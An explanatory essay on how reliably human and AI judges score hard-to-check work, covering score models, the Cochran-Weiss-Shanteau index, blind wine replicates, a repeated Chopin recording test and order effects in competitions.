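# Generalist and specialist evaluators: consistency, bias and the judging of hard cases

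## What makes a good judge: consistency, bias and discrimination

An evaluator judges work whose quality nobody can simply measure, such as a wine, a grant proposal, a mathematical proof, or the conduct of an AI system during a test. A generalist evaluator judges items from many fields without special training in the field of the item at hand, while a specialist has close experience of that field. Specialists are scarce and may have a stake in the field they are judging, so they are a less safe choice than they seem for work that is hard to check.

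In mathematics, for example, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on October 6, 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The problems span seventeen branches, and no referee specialises in all of them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution. Many readers will think their polemic goes too far, but they are right that a proof becomes accepted mathematics after other people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that human attention is limited.

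Some mathematicians already use AI as a broader judge of papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them. A mathematician with an interest in those areas checked each one, and all five were real. This suggests that the AI raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

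### AI judges and why oversight relies on them

An AI judge is a language model asked to score, compare or classify outputs, usually those of other models. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) treats such a judge as a combination of the model, the rubric it scores against and the prompt template that presents the item. A change to any of these can change the verdicts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) considers the judge unchanged when its instructions differ only in typos, line breaks or synonyms, so its scores should not change either. Reordering the rubric or reframing the task creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own test.

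The main reason for using AI judges is cost. If a developer wants to certify that the share of responses breaking a safety policy stays below some threshold, paying people to read every response is prohibitively expensive, as *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out. Large safety evaluations therefore increasingly rely on automated judges, whose errors carry over into any formal statement about that share. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that human supervision also scales badly when an AI agent works outside the reviewer's expertise. A bigger budget for reviewers may not solve that problem.

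Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 opens its summary of alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) with the results of an automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, an investigator model takes the model under test through 2,300 simulated sessions, and a separate judge model scores its behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions of safety, honesty and character. If every session is scored on every dimension, one audit produces about 69,000 scores. In the headline result, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Averaging over thousands of sessions removes much of a judge's random error, but not a consistent bias toward one of the models.

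Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), following Bowman and colleagues (2022), defines it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people on most skills relevant to the task. The paper also reports no documented case of a frontier lab using formal scalable oversight protocols in production. Anthropic's audit shows that AI judges are already in use without such protocols.

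Among people, specialists differ from generalists in their experience. The difference is harder to define for models, because a model can be specialised in its knowledge, its training or its instructions. It may know more about one field than another. Its developers may have trained it further on examples of judgments, which makes it a specialised judge model rather than a general-purpose model that only receives instructions. Or the expertise may be in the prompt, because an expert wrote the rubric. A model can be specialised in one of these ways without the others. For example, a specialised judge model may have learned a great deal about grading but no chemistry, so one should not expect it to judge as a chemist would.

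### A model of a single score

Suppose every item has a true quality. A simple model of the score that a judge gives it is then:

score = offset + slope × quality + error

The offset is the judge's bias, meaning personal leniency or severity. The slope is the judge's discrimination, which here means how many points the score moves when quality rises by one unit, not unfair treatment. The error is whatever differs from one occasion to the next, and its spread is the judge's variation. This three-part description comes from *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics* (Cao and Stokes, 2010), which examined the judges at a US wine competition to find out which of the three caused particular judges to disagree with the rest.

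A constant offset, such as marking everyone five points too high, does not affect a ranking if the same judge scores every entrant. It does harm when different entrants get different judges, or when there is a pass mark. AI judges also have large offsets. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports on twelve of them scoring student essays on the 0–1000 scale of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Their severity spanned 219 points, and moving from one version of a model to another shifted severity by as much as 133 points.

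Bias in the wider sense is any systematic shift in judgments that comes from something other than quality. Possible causes include the order of the items, an entrant's nationality and how close the work is to the judge's own. In the model, this bias is an offset that varies from item to item. It is the more damaging kind because it can rank the wrong item first even when one judge scores everything.

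Slope and error matter most in hard cases, meaning items whose correct judgment depends on a small difference or on knowledge that many judges lack. If two items differ in quality by one unit, a judge with a slope of 1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 will put the better item first only 64 percent of the time, because the gap between the two scores averages one point but has a standard deviation of about 2.8. A judge with a slope of 2 and the same error does so 76 percent of the time. If the items differ by eight units, both judges are right more than 99 percent of the time, and their results don't show which judge is better. A study that uses only easy items will therefore find generalists and specialists equal even if they differ.

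Choi and colleagues use a fuller version of this model, borrowed from educational testing. In their version, the probability that a judge gives an item a score of at least *k* is:

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the item's hidden quality, α is the discrimination parameter, and each βₖ is a threshold, the level of quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to award *k* or more. Raising all the thresholds together makes the judge more severe, so this shift replaces the offset in the simpler equation. α combines slope and error, since it rises when the judge responds more steeply to quality or makes less random error. This version suits five-point scales, where a judge can't add five points to every score.

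Observing the error term requires giving a judge the same item again without telling them. These repeats are called replicates, and organisers have included them in wine competitions. Within-judge consistency is how closely one judge's repeated judgments of the same item match. Consensus is how closely different judges' judgments of the same item match, and it can be low even when each judge is perfectly consistent. When an AI judge compares two answers, a tester can repeat the comparison with the answers swapped. The position flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the verdict changes, and it reflects both random error and any bias toward the first or second position.

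Agreement on yes-or-no verdicts also needs to be corrected for chance. Two judges who each pass 90 percent of items at random will agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 85 percent is only slightly better than chance. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with more than two judges and with missing scores.

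None of these measures establishes validity, which is whether a judgment tracks the quality it is meant to measure.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

The trouble with the score model is that true quality appears in it, and for hard-to-check work nobody knows the true quality. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* (2002) puts the point drily: external standards are seldom available in the domains where experts work, and that is why people need experts in the first place. Weiss and Shanteau responded with an index that requires only the judge's own scores. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, is the ratio of the variance between items to the variance within items:

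index = mean square between items / mean square within items

The numerator of the ratio measures how much a judge's responses differ between items, and the denominator measures how much they differ when the same item is repeated. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues note in *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009) that the calculation is the same as for the F ratio in analysis of variance, so any standard statistics program can do it.

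Take two judges who each score three items twice.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 84, 86 | 76, 80 |
| Item 2 | 85, 85 | 84, 88 |
| Item 3 | 86, 88 | 92, 96 |
| Mean square between items | 2.67 | 128 |
| Mean square within items | 1.33 | 8 |
| Index | 2 | 16 |

Judge B's item means are 78, 86 and 94, and the overall mean is 86. The squared distances of the item means from the overall mean are 64, 0 and 64, which add up to 128. Multiplying by two (the number of repeats) and dividing by two (the number of items minus one) gives 128 again. Each of B's six scores is 2 points from its item's mean, so the squared deviations add up to 24. Dividing by three (two scores minus one, for each of three items) gives 8.

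Judge A is more consistent than judge B. A's repeat scores differ by at most 2 points, while B's always differ by 4. But A's scores for item 2 fall inside the range of A's scores for item 1, while B's ranges do not overlap. A is also more consistent partly because A uses a narrow range of the scale. Stretching A's scores about their mean until the repeats vary as much as B's would leave A's index at 2, because it would increase the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Six scores are very few. If errors are normally distributed, a judge who could not tell the items apart would still have an index above 9.55 one time in twenty. B's index of 16 is above that threshold, but A's index of 2 is below it.

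Now add 5 to all of B's scores. The means move together, the differences stay as they were, and the index is still 16. It therefore contains no information about a constant bias. Putting the score model into the ratio shows why. With *n* repeats of each item and plenty of data, the index settles near:

1 + *n* × slope² × (variance of quality) / (variance of error)

The formula no longer contains the offset, but it still contains the variance of quality, so the index depends on the items as well as the judge. Suppose a judge has a slope of 1 and an error with a standard deviation of 2, and scores everything twice. The judge's index is near 33 on items whose quality has a standard deviation of 8, but about 1.5 on close items, with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing a generalist's index on a mixed batch with a specialist's index on a batch of near-equals would therefore be meaningless, and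 both have to judge the same items.

Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that other reliability statistics can mislead in the same way. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists and computed KR-20, a measure of how consistent the parts of a test are with one another. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the AI judge's marks and 0.5231 for error-free marks. Zhu then ran a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent and varied only how much the answers differed from one another. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, so a low value can reflect the answers rather than a bad judge. Comparing the marks with the correct labels also revealed a bias toward leniency that KR-20 had hidden. The judge credited 10.4 percent of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present.

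### Consistently tracking the wrong feature

A well-known objection to the index is that a bias can inflate it by reliably affecting certain items. A marker who rewards length, for example, will give long essays high marks every time, and will look both discriminating and consistent. Suppose Judge A favours whoever made item 3 and adds 5 points each time, so that the scores for item 3 become 91 and 93. A's index rises from 2 to 24.5 and overtakes B's, although A is no better at judging quality. A constant bias, which shifts every item's score by the same amount, does not change the index.

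Weiss and colleagues accept the general point, saying that a high index is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. They tested how much skill the index captures on two tasks with right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted toward a target. Rankings by the index and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. This is moderate support from small samples, and the tasks carry little risk of judging by the wrong feature, since everybody knows that the aim is to get the sum right or reach the target. Closeness to the group's average answer also tracked accuracy well in both experiments. That should hold when the group is competent, but people can also agree on poor answers.

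The index has identified expertise better than the objection might suggest. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* used it to reanalyse three earlier studies, and it detected group differences in expertise among auditors and subtle distinctions between subspecialties of agricultural judges. In personnel selection, irrelevant attributes were more informative than relevant ones. A plausible interpretation is that good judges can be identified partly by how little irrelevant information changes their scores.

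Testers can examine this directly in AI judges by rewriting the item. Dev and colleagues built two kinds of test. In one, they altered a response so that it clearly violated the rubric, which should flip the verdict. In the other, they changed only layout, wording or length, which should leave the score unchanged. A judge that scored by length alone would do badly on both. It would probably not flip its verdict on the rule-breaking version, which keeps the original's topic and overall structure, and its score would change when only the length did. Dev and colleagues ran four AI judges on four benchmarks and found that none was uniformly reliable and that simple formatting changes shifted some verdicts. The study used only ten to sixteen items per benchmark, so its test design is more useful than its exact scores.

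### Three hypotheses about breadth

The evidence on people and on models can decide between three hypotheses.

One possibility is that breadth makes evaluators worse at discriminating between items in hard cases. Generalists and specialists would then rank clearly different items the same way, but specialists would do better as the items got closer together or came to depend on knowledge of the field. In the numerical example above, this is the gap between 64 and 76 percent, which disappears when the items are eight units apart.

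Another view is that breadth does not make judgment worse. The best-known support comes from forecasting. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) studied "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of entrants each year in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. None of them was a subject-matter expert, because the questions ranged too widely for anyone to master, and the paper suggests "super-generalists" as a better name. In two surveys they tied or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on consistency, discrimination and logical coherence. Mellers and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30 percent on the same questions.

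This shows that breadth and good judgment can go together, but it falls well short of showing that breadth does no harm to judgment. The surveys had no group of specialists, and the superforecasters were chosen for past accuracy and had worked in elite teams, so their advantage may have little to do with breadth. The surveys measured discrimination as the distance between the numbers that people attached to "almost certain" and "almost impossible", which is weak evidence of how well they can tell close cases apart.

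The last hypothesis is that specialists gain discrimination but add bias. A specialist may notice finer differences but also favour their own school or project, or mark down a rival. The two effects can cancel. The judge with a slope of 2 picks the better of two close items 76 percent of the time. Adding a bias of one point toward the worse item lowers that to 64 percent, the same as for the judge with half the slope. Replicates alone would not reveal the bias, since a judge with a steady bias repeats it. To find it, a study has to vary something other than quality, such as whose work the specialist is judging.

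## Experts who judge the same item twice

Giving a judge the same item twice, as a replicate, separates the judge's own error from differences in taste between judges. When two wine judges give the same wine 82 and 91, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may just like different wines. If one judge gives those scores to two glasses from the same bottle, the gap is the judge's own error.

To see why this works, add a term for taste to the score model, meaning how much this judge likes this particular item beyond what its general quality would explain:

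score = offset + slope × quality + taste + error

Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the offset, the quality and the taste, which are the same both times, and leaves only the difference between the two errors. If a judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores for two glasses of the same wine will differ by about 2.3 points on average. With three glasses, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 3.4 points. The organiser can use such gaps to estimate the size of the error without knowing how good the wine is.

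The judge must score the same item twice without recognising it the second time, because a judge who recognised it could repeat the earlier score.

### The California State Fair

The best-known replicate test took place at the California State Fair's wine competition from 2005 to 2008. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges each year. Each panel of four experts received a flight (a set of wines for one sitting) of 30 glasses, which included hidden triplicates, three glasses of the same wine poured from the same bottle. Serving the triplicates from one bottle in one flight rules out differences between bottles and changes in a judge from one day to the next.

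About 10 percent of the judges, or six or seven people a year, kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The rest fell in between.

Medal groups are a harsh way to measure consistency, because a small change in score can change the medal. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine, for example, sets bronze at 80 points, silver at 85 and gold at 90. If the judge with an error of 2 points gives a wine an average score of 87.5, in the middle of the silver band, all three glasses will get silver about 49 percent of the time. If the average is exactly 85, they will get the same medal only about 24 percent of the time, even though the judge is equally consistent in both cases.

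Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked than about the ones they liked. Faults may be easier to recognise than excellence, but the scale could produce some of this pattern by itself. On the scale above, any score from 0 to 79 earns no medal, so a judge can score a bad wine ten points differently the second time and still give it the same result.

Hodgson then ran an analysis of variance for every panel. This method splits the variation in a panel's scores into parts, such as the differences between wines and the differences between judges, and compares each with the variation among glasses of the same wine. Only about half of the panels based their awards solely on the quality of the wine. In the others, the awards also depended on who was judging. The true share of panels that judged on quality alone may be lower, since noisy scores make real differences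 between judges harder to detect.

### Whether the consistent judges stay consistent

Hodgson told the *Observer* newspaper in 2013 that judges who were consistent one year were ordinary the next. If so, a competition could not make its judging more consistent by keeping the judges who did well one year and dropping the rest.

That is what we would expect if luck decided who passed. If every judge had the same 10 percent chance each year, about one in a hundred would pass two years running, and judges who passed one year would be no more likely than the others to pass the next.

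*The latent distribution of a rating observed* (2022) treats each score as one draw from the range of scores the judge might have given. It used data from a commercial competition where 72 judges scored blind triplicates (the same item presented three times without their knowledge), and found that the judges' ratings did not all follow the same distribution.

These findings are compatible, because three glasses provide very little evidence about one judge's consistency. Suppose a judge's true error has a standard deviation of 4 points. In 95 percent of triplicates, the standard deviation of the three scores will fall between about 0.6 and 7.7. The same judge can therefore appear very consistent one year and very inconsistent the next without having changed. To estimate a judge's error to within about 25 percent, an organiser would need around fifteen triplicates, or 45 glasses. A few unusually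 erratic judges might stand out sooner, but rankings based on one or two triplicates mostly reflect luck.

It is also unclear how far consistency on one wine carries over to others. For *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, randomly chosen members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted one South African Sauvignon Blanc three times and five other Sauvignon Blancs once each, and did the same with Pinotage, a South African red. The researchers expected tasters who were reliable on the repeated wine to be reliable on the others, which was largely true for the Sauvignon Blancs but barely true for the Pinotages. Only one wine of each kind was repeated, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, a judge's consistency depends partly on what is being judged, and someone who passes a test on white wines may not be consistent on reds.

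### Better than guessing

Hodgson's results don't support the claim that wine judging is random, though they are sometimes read that way. In *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), Jeffrey Bodington examined four tastings that included blind replicates. Few judges were perfectly consistent, but on the whole the judges gave replicates closer ratings than chance alone would be likely to produce. About one-third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds came within two.

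These results look much better than Hodgson's 10 percent, partly because the standard is looser. Whether it is too loose depends on the purpose. An error of two ranks hardly matters to someone who wants to avoid the worst wines on a list, but it matters a great deal in a competition where the best few entries are nearly equal, which is the kind of hard case where a specialist's judgment is supposed to be useful.

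In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Ashton (2012) used correlations to compare wine judges with experts in other fields, such as medicine. Wine judges averaged about 0.50 for reliability (within-judge consistency) and about 0.34 for consensus (agreement between judges). Both figures were lower than those for experts in the other fields.

Wine judges seem to share more of their taste than their scores suggest, because much of the disagreement between them comes from each judge's own inconsistency. Random error limits how closely judges' scores can agree. If two judges each have a reliability of 0.50 and their errors are independent, their scores cannot correlate at more than 0.50 on average, even if their tastes are identical. Dividing the average correlation between judges, 0.34, by their average reliability, 0.50, gives 0.68 as an estimate of how well their scores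 would correlate without the error. This estimate is rough because the two averages may not come from the same judges and wines.

By the same reasoning, a judge's reliability limits the validity of their scores. If reliability is 0.50, the scores cannot correlate with true quality at more than about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. Averaging repeated scores raises this limit. By the standard formula, the mean of three independent tastings would have a reliability of 0.75, which raises the limit to about 0.87. Few competitions could pour every wine three times for every judge, but repeating a question to an AI judge is easy.

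### A judge who gives everything the same score

A replicate test measures how consistently a judge scores the same wine, so a judge can pass it without responding to quality. For example, a judge who gives 84 points to all 30 wines in the flight matches every replicate perfectly.

The problem also affects judges who are merely cautious. A judge who gave silver at random to four wines in five would give silver to all three glasses of a triplicate about half the time. Favouring certain scores can have a similar effect. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* reports an analysis of 8,400 ratings in which scores spiked just below the thresholds for bronze, silver and gold. A judge who often settles on 84 will, for reasons unrelated to the wine, match their own earlier scores more often than somebody who uses the whole scale.

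In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2014), Hodgson and Cao designed a test based on the premise that an expert will give similar scores to identical wines. "Similar" can mean the same award or include neighbouring awards on a scale from no award to gold. To allow for luck, they worked out how likely a judge would be to pass by chance under each definition.

The definition of consistency greatly affects how often a judge would pass by chance. A judge who picked among four awards at random, with equal chances, would give all three glasses the same award 6 percent of the time. If neighbouring awards also count as similar, the figure rises to 34 percent. Random awards would match even more often if the judge used some awards more than others, so assuming equal chances makes the test look harder to pass by luck than it is.

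When Hodgson and Cao applied their test to a major competition, few judges passed. Many of those who failed had extensive experience in the wine industry, which led the researchers to question their premise. Experience doesn't guarantee that judges will give the same wine the same award twice, though it may make them better at describing wine or advising a winemaker.

Comparing judges with one another would expose a judge who gives every wine 84, because a constant score cannot correlate with anything. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) made this comparison for 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines at a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings had a strong positive correlation with those of the others, but about 10 percent of the judges gave ratings that Bodington could not distinguish from random ones. However, a judge with an unusual palate could also look random, even if they gave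 replicates of the same wine identical scores. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index can expose the constant scorer without mistaking the consistent judge with an unusual palate for a random one, as long as the flight contains wines that differ.

Methods that make judges more consistent can also make their judgments less valid. Parncutt (2018), in *The reliability/validity of cognitive/emotional approaches to the evaluation of musical performance*, discusses having music jurors score separate aspects of a performance and combining those scores into a total. This makes the scores more reliable. But experts disagree about which aspects to include and how to weight them, and a fixed list may fail to credit an excellent performance of an unexpected kind. Parncutt concludes that good competitions leave jurors free and accept lower reliability, because validity matters more.

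Making jurors more consistent reduces validity when it means they must ignore part of what they hear. Parncutt goes too far in saying that more reliable procedures tend to be less valid in general. Averaging several judgments improves reliability without reducing validity, because it removes random error, which never helps a judge track quality.

### Tired palates

Defenders of wine judges reasonably reply that the test conditions were bad. Thirty wines is a lot for one sitting. Alcohol, acid and tannin build up, and the same wine may taste different in the twenty-eighth glass than in the third. The errors would then come from palate fatigue rather than a lack of skill.

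Bodington's analysis of replicates gives this some support, since the results were sensitive to the judges' capabilities and to the mechanics of the tasting. *Rate the Raters* also describes a programme to monitor variations in competition protocol that may affect the ratings. But *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* describes some of the proposed factors as anecdotal, and so as hypotheses that still need testing.

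To test directly whether fatigue is the main cause, researchers could give the same judges the same triplicates in flights of ten and in flights of thirty. If it is, the gaps between replicate scores should be much smaller in the short flights and should grow toward the end of the long ones.

Hodgson's study measured how consistent experts were in a busy competition, and the same people might do better in a quiet room with six glasses. The study also had no comparison group of non-specialists, so it can't show whether expertise made the judges more consistent. These limits matter for any claim about expertise, but they matter less to winemakers, because judges awarded their medals after tasting long flights of wines.

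### The same Chopin recording twice

Judging music doesn't depend on the palate, and a recording is exactly the same each time. Maria Manturzewska, a Polish psychologist of music, used recordings from the 1960 Chopin competition in Warsaw, where she had also studied how much the jury members agreed with each other. *The reliability of evaluation musical performance by music experts* describes how listeners heard seven recordings of Chopin's *Polonaise-Fantaisie*, five different performances and two repeats, without knowing who was playing.

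Three groups took part:

| Listeners | Setting | Ratings | Pairs of repeated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 carefully selected music experts | Individually, in a laboratory | 70 | 20 |
| 60 professional pianists, all professors at Polish music academies | In groups | 420 | 120 |
| 30 musical novices | Same recordings | 210 | 60 |

They rated each performance and described it in words. Because the study included novices, its design is better than Hodgson's for finding out what expertise adds. Later work on brass players and other musicians also compares judges with different levels of expertise.

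Manturzewska published the detailed results in Polish. *Chopin 2025* (2025), a Polish Press Agency (PAP) interview with the music psychologist Julia Kaleńska-Rodzaj, gives an account in English. The experts did not recognise the repeated performances and rated them differently each time. Their ratings were influenced by what they had just heard. For instance, the same recording might follow a poor performance the first time and a moderately good one the second.

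Kaleńska-Rodzaj uses the experiment to illustrate biases including the contrast effect, in which judges rate a moderately good performance higher after a weaker one and lower after an outstanding one.

The interview gives no figure for the size of the shift and no separate result for the novices. It is also unreliable on some details. It counts competition jurors among the listeners, whereas Manturzewska says the comparison was with experts who were not on the jury. It gives 4 to 25 as the range of scores for the best performance, but Manturzewska reports that range for the whole top quarter of the pianists. The account is therefore decent evidence that context changed the experts' ratings, but not of how much.

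Professional musicians can fail to notice that they are hearing the same recording twice, even though research cited by Anglada Tort and Mullensiefen (2017) found them more sensitive than non-musicians to fine variations and better at recognising melodies. Anglada Tort and Mullensiefen point out that recognising a melody is a very different task from recognising a repeated recording. In Manturzewska's experiment, every performer played the same piece, so the melody could not help listeners identify a repeat. Their failure to notice also helps the experiment, because it means that they were not copying their first rating.

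The contrast effect complicates the subtraction at the start of this section. If a recording follows a weak performance the first time and a strong one the second, the effect of context does not cancel, and the difference between the two ratings contains bias as well as random error. Suppose a listener's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the change of context moves the rating by 3. An analyst who ignored the context would estimate the standard deviation at about 2.9 points, which is nearly 50% too high.

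Some of the apparently random error in Hodgson's figures for the State Fair judges may be a predictable response to the previous glass. When a flight includes three glasses of the same wine, each usually follows a different wine. In Parncutt's example of this effect, an average wine may get an above-average score because the one before it was poor.

An experimenter could separate random error from the effect of context by repeating some items after the same predecessor and others after a different one. The first set would measure the random error, and any extra variation in the second would come from the context. The two need different remedies, so it matters which is larger. According to PAP, the Chopin competition holds its auditions in sessions with breaks to keep the jurors' perception fresh. This may well reduce errors from tiredness, but it does much less about contrast between performers,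 since nearly every pianist still plays after somebody else.

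## How the order of appearance changes expert scores

Many competition organisers draw lots to decide the order of performance. The draw creates a natural experiment, in which chance assigns people to conditions much as a researcher would. In any one year the best pianist may play last, but over many years late performers should be no more talented than early ones. If they finish higher on average, something other than talent is affecting the results.

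The order of appearance may affect how people perform as well as how the jury scores them. A pianist who opens the final may play worse because of nerves, and a singer who has watched the others may try harder. Drawing the order at random rules out talent as the explanation for a difference in scores, but it doesn't by itself show whether the judges were biased or the slot changed the performance.

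### The Queen Elisabeth Competition

Much of the research on order in music comes from the Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium. Twelve finalists play over six evenings, two per evening, in an order that the organisers draw before the competition begins and keep for every round. If position made no difference, the finalists in each slot would finish in 6.5th place on average. Over eleven competitions, the average for a single slot has a standard error of about one place, so it would have to be roughly two places away from 6.5 to stand out from chance. Averages for whole evenings are more precise because each covers twice as many finalists.

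Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that finalists who played on the first day were less likely to finish near the top and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to, especially in the piano contests. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, analysed all the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999. Musicians did better if they played later in the week or later on a given day. Women ranked lower in the piano contests, and Soviet finalists ranked higher before 1990. Those two results are harder to interpret because sex and nationality, unlike playing order, are not assigned by lot, and the groups may have differed in how well they played.

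A good slot can also help a pianist's career. Highly ranked pianists have more success later, but that could be because of the ranking or because they play better. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours used the random draw that sets the order of performance to separate the two explanations. A lucky slot raises a pianist's rank without improving their playing, so if lucky pianists also have better careers, the rank itself must be helping.

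*Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) studies 132 finalists from eleven piano competitions between 1952 and 1991. It reports that each place gained in the ranking added about 2.4 points to a pianist's later rating by music critics, on a scale from 0 to 48. A simple comparison of ranks and ratings, which ignores talent, gives about 1.5 points. The larger figure has a standard error of 0.7, so the two may not really differ. It also relies partly on the pianist's sex, which the analysis used alongside the draw for order of appearance as a source of differences in rank unrelated to talent. This is a weakness because critics and record companies may have treated men and women differently whatever their rank.

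Ginsburgh attributes the order effect to an unusual rule that gives finalists one week to learn a new concerto, which the jurors don't know either. Jurors may grow less severe as they get used to the piece, over the week and between the first and second performer of an evening. This could well be true in Belgium, but it can't explain order effects in contests where every entrant performs something different.

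### Songs, skating and a much larger piano competition

In the Eurovision Song Contest, each country enters its own song. Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, analysed 758 songs from the 41 contests between 1957 and 1997, when juries decided the result. In a contest with 20 songs, the last song finished about 2.3 places higher than one near the beginning, after allowing for differences between countries. The opening song was an exception and did about as well as the last.

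Later performers get higher scores even when judges score each act immediately. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that ratings rose with position in Eurovision, both when judges scored each act immediately and when they scored all the acts at the end. Ratings also rose with position in the World and European figure skating championships, where judges score each skater immediately. Bruine de Bruin (2006) confirmed the skating result with a larger dataset. In skating, the first-round draw can also affect second-round scores, because skaters who score well in the first round skate later in the second.

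In Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*, Bruine de Bruin cautions that the results do not mean the judges are failing to do their jobs. The performers may account for the pattern.

The largest study, *Does Order Distort Evaluation?* (Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi, 2026), found a different pattern in about 1.85 million observations from Japan's largest piano competition. A computer sets the order at random, and the pianists learn it only on the day. Five judges each give a score out of ten. The first pianist scored 0.117 standard deviations lower than those who played eleventh or later. The penalty shrank to 0.077 for the second pianist and 0.063 for the third, and had almost disappeared by the tenth. Playing last did not raise a pianist's score.

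For most pianists, this handicap of 0.037 points out of ten is small. By comparison, a single judge who changes a score by the minimum step of 0.1 moves the five-judge average by 0.02. But the handicap can still decide the result for a pianist right at the pass mark, which is a hard case in the sense used here. It was greatest at the advanced levels, where the first three pianists lost about a third of a standard deviation.

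### When going late does not help

In the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking competition, all the contestants bake the same thing and the judges taste the results without knowing who made them. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges favoured the first dish they tasted and found no advantage for the last. According to Villanova University's *Sweetest of Studies*, the researchers watched 14 seasons of the show and versions from six other countries. The bakers have finished before the tasting starts, so nerves and extra effort during the judging can't explain the result. Food may differ from music because the first mouthful tastes strongest, or because the judges are hungriest then.

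The evidence from gymnastics is mixed. Damisch and colleagues found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics scored higher after a high-scoring predecessor. But the order was not random, because coaches often put their best gymnast last, which places good gymnasts next to each other. Kurt Rotthoff found no such effect at the 2009 World Championships, although later gymnasts scored higher overall. Coaches could influence the order there too.

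Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, avoided this problem by studying 1,434 routines, all from finals with a randomly drawn starting order. Among women, each later position added 0.044 standard deviations to the execution score, or about 0.3 between the first and last of eight finalists. Among men, the figure was 0.006, indistinguishable from zero. They also found no sign that a gymnast's score depended on the previous gymnast's score.

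The gap between the estimates for men and women is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the order effect could be the same for both. If it does differ, Joustra and colleagues plausibly suggest that judges of women's gymnastics have more room for subjective judgment, since they can deduct points for a lack of artistry.

### Memory, comparison and calibration

One explanation is memory. Judges who score at the end have to recall every act, and people tend to recall the first and last items in a series best. If judges give more credit to what they remember well, the first and last acts gain. This fits the older Eurovision results and half of the *Bake Off* pattern. But Haan and colleagues point out that there is no obvious reason why a well-remembered song should get a higher score, since people remember terrible songs too. Memory also poorly explains the skating results, because skating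 judges score each performance before they have had time to forget it. Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges form an impression of each act as it happens, regardless of when they hand in their scores.

Comparison can favour later acts even when judges forget nothing. A judge compares each new act with earlier ones but pays most attention to the act on stage, so its distinctive features count for more than theirs. Strong performers have more distinctive strengths than weaknesses, so each new act tends to gain from the comparison. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) discusses this explanation alongside results from New Wave, an international contest where judges hold up a score card after each song. Later singers ranked higher there, even after the researchers excluded everyone who had sung first. The explanation predicts a steady rise in scores,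 which fits New Wave and figure skating but not the Japanese pianists, whose scores level off.

The quality of the previous performance might also matter, as the contrast effect in the repeated Chopin recordings suggests. The relationship was the opposite in the Japanese competition, where pianists scored slightly higher when the previous pianist had scored well. Judges may carry part of one score over to the next, or their severity may drift slowly, which would also make neighbouring scores similar.

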